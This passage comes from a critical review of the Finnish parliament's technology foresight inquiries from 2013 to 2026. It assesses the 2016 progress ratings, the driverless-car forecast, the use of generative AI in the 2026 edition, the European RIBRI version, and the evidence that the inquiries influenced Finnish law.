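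Two years later the committee's project tested that judgment. *Humanoid robots from now to 2040’s* (Björkroth, Jussila and colleagues, 2025) mainly examined whether generative AI could help to assess effects on society. Linturi and Maria Höyssä, the committee's senior adviser, worked on both publications. The pilot covered only humanoid robots, the successors of the walking robot with hands from 2013, so it could test whether AI produces sensible ideas about one technology but not whether it applies the same standard to a hundred. A common standard was the authors' main reason for having two people do all the scoring.

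During the pilot, AI models gained "deep research" modes, which search the web at length and write a report with sources. According to the project history by Linturi and colleagues, this made it possible to also use AI to scan systematically for new technology. The third full edition, carried out in 2025 and 2026, used generative AI in most steps. It has the same five authors as the pilot, and Kuusi is not one of them.

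Björkroth and colleagues wanted the 2026 edition to update the picture of technology and to find out how far AI can support a full inquiry under explicit constraints. The procedure starts with written descriptions. Those of the hundred technologies guided the search for evidence, and those of the twenty networks guided the assessment of social effects. Maturity and impact are scored against written criteria. Each technology's entry lists its sources, its maturity and the areas it is likely to affect. The authors sorted the technologies into twelve groups, up from ten in 2018.

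The edition has a 90-page summary and more than 2,000 pages of appendices, which the authors designed mainly for AI systems to read. They gave the material a standard structure and published it with instructions, so that anyone can connect it to an AI model and ask questions. Linturi also built a version in ChatGPT that works with a free account. The authors warn that the quality of the answers depends on the model, even when the data and instructions are identical.

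For a busy legislator, asking an AI a question is easier than searching a 485-page book. But the reader then relies on AI twice, first to produce the assessments and then to find and explain them. Two members of the same committee could ask different models the same question and get different answers. They can still check the sources and reasoning in the appendices, though few people will do so often.

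AI could also remedy some of the weaknesses of RTI 2018, because with AI it takes much less work to set separate maturity values for each network and to score the combinations a second time independently. A second model could score all 2,000 combinations, and people could concentrate on those where the two models' scores differ.

However, language models are trained on existing text and may favour expectations that many people have already written down. Kuusi had a similar complaint about Delphi surveys. This bias is a serious risk for a method meant to find unexpected breakthroughs, and live web searches reduce it only if the model identifies an unusual result as important.

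The reliability of the new scores depends heavily on how often people checked and corrected them, but the edition's published summary gives no figure for this. A useful test would be to give an AI model the 1,600 news links from 2018 and compare its scores with Linturi and Kuusi's, though this would be imperfect because a current model has also learned what happened after 2018.

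## Did the forecasts hold up, and how was the work received?

By Linturi's own assessment, the technologies that RTI 2013 ranked highest advanced faster than the rest over the next three years. RTI 2013 also forecast that driverless cars would be ready for mass production by 2020, which was too early. City planners, researchers and the European Commission have used the inquiries, but there is little evidence that they changed Finnish law.

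### The 2016 follow-up

In early 2016 Linturi went back to the hundred technologies of RTI 2013 for a follow-up study that the Committee for the Future had ordered. He drew on about a thousand news items that 132 members of the Facebook group had posted since September 2013, and he searched for advances the group had missed. He then rated each technology's progress, with five as the top rating, and averaged the ratings for each quarter of the Finnish list:

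| Rank in 2013 | Average progress by 2016 |
|---|---|
| 1–25 | 3.64 |
| 26–50 | 3.36 |
| 51–75 | 3.00 |
| 76–100 | 2.76 |

By his account, 18 of the top 25 had made significant progress. Ten of them got the highest rating, including DNA sequencing, self-driving cars, 3D printing of goods and solar energy. When he left out the Finnish factors, the gap between the top and bottom quarters grew slightly.

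Vähämäki called this the key result of the study and concluded that the model can predict how fast technologies will progress. Linturi, more cautiously, conceded that the result was not very surprising, because the formula already included readiness and investment, but he thought it "neither obvious nor trivial". He argued that a technology with many uses not only attracts more money but can also develop in one network if powerful interests block it in another.

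This may be true, but the averages do not show it. Maturity contributed up to 8 of the 11 points in the second bracket of the global formula. A technology already on sale in 2013 had companies and customers, so it would probably have made visible progress even if its impact points had no predictive value. Linturi had the numbers to rank the technologies by maturity and investment alone, and then check whether adding the impact points improved the prediction, but he reports no such comparison.

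The groups are also small. If ratings within each quarter typically varied by about one point, chance alone would often produce a gap of 0.3 between two groups of 25. The gap between the top and bottom quarters is much larger, at 0.88, but the gaps between neighbouring quarters are only 0.24 to 0.36. The descending order is therefore much less certain than the difference between the top and bottom quarters.

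A bigger problem is that Linturi knew how he had ranked each technology when he rated its progress. The other three evaluators from 2013 (Kuusi, Ahlqvist and Hietanen) sat on the steering group. The test would have been much better if someone who had never seen the ranking had rated the same news items.

The news evidence was also uneven. DNA sequencing had about twenty links, while gamification, which had four stars in 2013, had only one link, to its Wikipedia article. Linturi found no news coverage or significant research on gamification as a field of its own, but still judged that it had clearly progressed.

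News stories also tend to report plans and promises. Vactrains, which would run through airless tubes, got a four for progress. Linturi's evidence was a Hyperloop test track under construction in California, with an estimated speed of 1,200 km/h. Ten years later, no Hyperloop carries paying passengers. His links on health monitoring include "needle-free" blood tests at the American pharmacy chain Walgreens, which offered them with Theranos, a company that later collapsed in a fraud scandal. Such mistakes could also make the method look worse. Vactrains had only one star, so their generous rating raised the average progress rating of the bottom quarter.

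### What the 2013 list got wrong

Linturi proposed removing several technologies that had stalled. Two of them had three stars. Devices that continuously record a person's life and make it searchable had hardly advanced, apart from dashboard cameras, and cloud computing had overtaken grid computing, which pools the spare capacity of many separate computers. He also saw no breakthrough coming in nanocarbon camera sensors, which had two stars. Nobody had made progress in using DNA for mass data storage, and he found no development at all in nanoradio. Each of these had one star.

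He also wanted to remove "Open data and big data", in this case because it had progressed so fast that the category had become too broad to be useful.

Broad entries are hard to prove wrong. The entry "Electronic money, time banks" had four stars. Time banks, where people trade hours of work instead of money, made no significant progress, while Bitcoin and mobile payments grew quickly. Linturi kept electronic money in the entry and moved time banks to another. This was consistent with what the evaluators had said in advance, that a single successful solution could justify an entry's rank, but it means a broad entry can succeed even if half of it fails.

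The averages also cover only the original hundred technologies, so they don't show how many important ones the list overlooked, which a legislator relying on it would want to know. Linturi proposed about fifteen new entries, including blockchain, the internet of things, indoor farming under LED lamps, carbon capture and general AI. Some of these overlapped with existing entries, and some had barely begun in 2013.

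### Comparing the networks in 2013 and 2018

RTI 2018 made another comparison possible. For each network, Linturi and colleagues divided the total score of all hundred technologies in 2018 by the total for 2013, took the logarithm and multiplied it by ten. On this scale, 3 means that the score doubled and 10 means that it grew tenfold. Some of the results are:

| Network | Published figure | 2018 score relative to 2013 |
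|---|---|---|
| Passenger transport | 6.7 | 4.7 times |
| Logistics | 6.3 | 4.3 times |
| Work and income | 5.9 | 3.9 times |
| Health care | 2.6 | 1.8 times |
| Energy supply | 2.3 | 1.7 times |
| Proficiency and its proof (education) | 1.0 | 1.3 times |
| Redressing disabilities | 0.8 | 1.2 times |

The figures compare two sets of expectations, drawn up by largely the same people. The authors read them as the speed at which each challenger regime is advancing, but the score for passenger transport could more than quadruple without any more people riding in driverless cars, if the evaluators became more confident that people eventually would.

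The change of scales makes the figures even harder to interpret. Linturi and colleagues say that the results remained "sufficiently comparable" at the level of networks, but they do not explain how they converted the scores. If they multiplied impact points by maturity in both years, a technology at the top of the maturity scale would go from 4 to 7 without any progress, which would add 2.4 to the published figure. In that case, the five of the twenty networks with figures of 2.4 or less might not have advanced at all. If Linturi and colleagues instead used each edition's own formula, the multiplier for a fully mature technology with top marks would fall from 11 to 7. This would subtract about 2 from the published figure, which would then understate the growth.

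Such an error would affect all the networks in roughly the same way, so their ranking is more reliable than the figures themselves. But the networks also changed. The two networks about work were new in 2018, yet the comparison lists growth figures of 5.9 and 5.8 for them. The authors must have matched them with 2013 networks that covered something else, but they do not say which.

Events soon affected two of the slow networks, education (19th of the twenty) and energy (17th). While the article was under review, the covid-19 pandemic forced schools and universities to teach remotely, and the authors noted that the war in Ukraine seemed to be speeding up the change in energy supply. The ranking may have been right about the years before 2018, but a low figure is weak evidence that a ministry has plenty of time.

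### The driverless car

Passenger transport ranked first in the comparison, but its main forecast was already behind schedule. In RTI 2013, Linturi and colleagues reported that experts and manufacturers expected the technology for driverless traffic to be ready for mass production by 2020. They named nine companies developing or testing it, including Google, Toyota and Volvo. Fully automated test cars had by then driven about a million kilometres in normal traffic without a collision.

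In 2020 no manufacturer was selling a car that could drive anywhere without a person ready to take over. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public that October, but only in part of the Phoenix area. As of 2026, Waymo and Chinese companies such as Baidu carry paying passengers in driverless cars in a number of cities. The authors were right that the technology would work, which many people doubted in 2013, but wrong about how soon it would be ready for ordinary roads everywhere.

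Linturi and Kuusi were slow to notice that self-driving cars were delayed. In 2016 Linturi gave the cars the top rating for progress, based partly on Elon Musk's promise that by the end of 2018 a Tesla would drive itself to its owner, across the whole United States if necessary. That did not happen. RTI 2018 still placed driverless vehicles two steps short of full maturity.

The date came partly from companies that hoped to sell the cars and so had an incentive to sound confident. Vähämäki had suspected that other technology lists reflected their authors' interests. A method that relies on technology news can pick up the same bias from its sources, even if its authors have nothing to sell.

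The million shared cars and the savings of €10–20 billion a year describe a complete change of regime, which the authors did not expect by 2020. Finland has nothing like such a fleet in 2026, so nobody can yet check the savings. Lower running costs and fewer collisions account for at most about €9 billion, so the rest depends largely on the value of time. RTI 2013 estimates that Finns spend about 700 million hours driving, but puts no price on them. At €10 an hour they would be worth €7 billion, which brings the total to €16 billion. This estimate is generous because passengers in a robot car would still spend those hours travelling, even if they could read or sleep. Shared cars would also have to drive some distance empty between passengers.

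RTI 2013 was more accurate about the legal obstacles to driverless cars than about the timing. Finnish law restricted such cars on public roads. RTI 2013 proposed that parliament rethink the division between car rental, taxis and public transport, since a shared robot car could be any of the three, and place liability on whoever is best able to prevent an accident. Small robot buses were on trial in ordinary traffic in Helsinki by 2016. An act that took effect in 2018 brought the rules on different transport services together and lifted the limits on the number of taxi licences. This helped with the division between services, but the act also covered services with human drivers, and the government had many other reasons to pass it.

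A wrong date matters to planners. RTI 2013 warned that cities were still planning parking garages that would open only after driverless cars had arrived. It put the cost of a parking space in new urban areas at €40,000–80,000. A city that left out a thousand spaces on this advice would have saved €40–80 million, but its residents would have been short of parking for years. The advice could still make sense for a building that will stand until 2060. A planner would need a range of dates to decide, but RTI 2013 gave only one.

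### Who used the inquiries?

Linturi and colleagues write that educators, company research departments, ministries and city planners have read RTI 2018 widely. They count hundreds of articles, theses and reports that discuss or cite it, most of them Finnish. Future skills and professions have been a regular topic in the press. The City of Helsinki used RTI 2018 as a source for its 2020 vision for the city centre, which guides land use and transport planning.

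Some of the other uses are not fully independent. Linturi and colleagues mention a study of Finland's photonics industry that refers to RTI 2018 several times, but the Committee for the Future published both. In 2016 Linturi pointed out that RTI 2013 was the main source on technology for a report on technology and well-being, which he had written himself for Sitra, the Finnish innovation fund.

For the 2016 follow-up, the Committee for the Future also had Linturi ask six organisations, including Sitra, the Academy of Finland and VTT (Ahlqvist's employer at the time of RTI 2013), whether they would contribute to a shared database of new technologies and Finnish expertise. All six replied, mostly with cautious approval, and several warned against building another separate system. This shows that important organisations took the project seriously, but Linturi had asked about future cooperation,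 so their answers are not evidence of whether the forecasts were good.

The request that led to the 2020 study of genetic engineering is better evidence of demand. The European Commission had asked member states about new genomic techniques. Finland's Board for Gene Technology coordinated the Finnish response and asked the committee whether it had considered the subject since 2018. Linturi then updated the material on the relevant technologies and the motives of the organisations involved.

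The committee itself ordered the pandemic study, in which Linturi went through the twenty networks to see how technology was reducing the harm from covid-19 and how the pandemic was affecting the move towards each challenger regime. For the 2021 study of sustainable development, he reused the regimes as possible goals. The three studies show that the framework is flexible, and they gave the authors a chance to revise their evidence. But Linturi wrote all of them, so they do not show whether other researchers would get similar results with the method.

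### The European version

The method's most substantial use outside Finland was in a European Commission project. In his preface to the English edition of RTI 2013, Vähämäki had suggested that the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme could pay for an international version. In summer 2017 the Commission started a project connected with Horizon 2020, called the Radical Innovation Breakthrough Inquirer (RIBRI), to "Europeanise" the method. Philine Warnke and nine colleagues, including Kuusi, published the final report, *100 Radical Innovation Breakthroughs for the future*, in June 2019.

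They kept the number of developments at a hundred but changed how they found and assessed them. They selected the developments by combining machine-learning software with human judgment, then consulted experts and analysed patents and publications. These methods gave them more outside evidence than RTI 2013 had and answered some of the objections to letting two people do the scoring. They also assessed Europe's strength in research, whereas RTI 2013 had assessed Finland's.

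RIBRI started from the 2013 method because the team collected most of its data before RTI 2018 came out. It therefore shows that the Commission found the original idea worth developing, but it does not test the 2018 scores. Kuusi made a preliminary comparison, in Finnish, of the two studies' implications for work, but the 2022 article defers a full comparison. That is a pity, because comparing two lists of a hundred items from the same years and a common starting point would show how much the choice of method matters.

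### Praise, criticism and influence on law

Much of the strongest praise comes from Vähämäki. In the preface to RTI 2018, he recommends the method on the grounds that the OECD had used it in its 2016 outlook on science and technology as one of the best national foresight methods in the world. The OECD's citation is a sign of interest abroad, but it is not evidence of how often the forecasts come true.

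His argument in 2016 was weaker. He had called the first study unique in Europe and perhaps the world, and he considered this confirmed because nobody who discussed the study had objected, though people who doubt such a claim seldom write to its author.

Three anonymous reviewers commented on the 2022 article before the *European Journal of Futures Research* accepted it. In 2018 the same journal published an article in which Koukios and Sacio-Szymańska applied the tool to the bioeconomy. Vasamo's 2015 article is more critical, but she was not an outsider. None of this is an independent check of the hundred forecasts against what happened.

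The claims that the report influenced law come from its authors and the committee. Linturi wrote in 2016 that many little-known topics from RTI 2013 had moved forward in government, and that some had led to regulatory changes that opened new markets. He did not name those topics there. Light electric vehicles and drones are plausible candidates, since both appear in RTI 2013 and Finland relaxed its rules on both. But by his own account many other countries were also easing their drone rules, and they are unlikely to have done so because of a Finnish report.

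Linturi and colleagues make a more modest claim for RTI 2018. They report that experts have cited it in many parliamentary hearings and that the Committee for the Future refers to it regularly in its statements. They also disclose that two of them, Höyssä and Vähämäki, helped draft those statements, so the committee had help from people who knew the study well and wanted to use it. This is a good way to get research into parliament, but it makes the citations weak evidence that the study persuaded anyone else.

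The hundred legislative objectives of 2018 would allow a better test. The committee included them in both the study and its own statement, so a dated public list exists. A researcher could check which objectives later became law, and whether the government's bills or the hearings on them cite RTI 2018. To separate its influence from changes that were coming anyway, the researcher would also need to know which objectives ministries were already working on in 2018.
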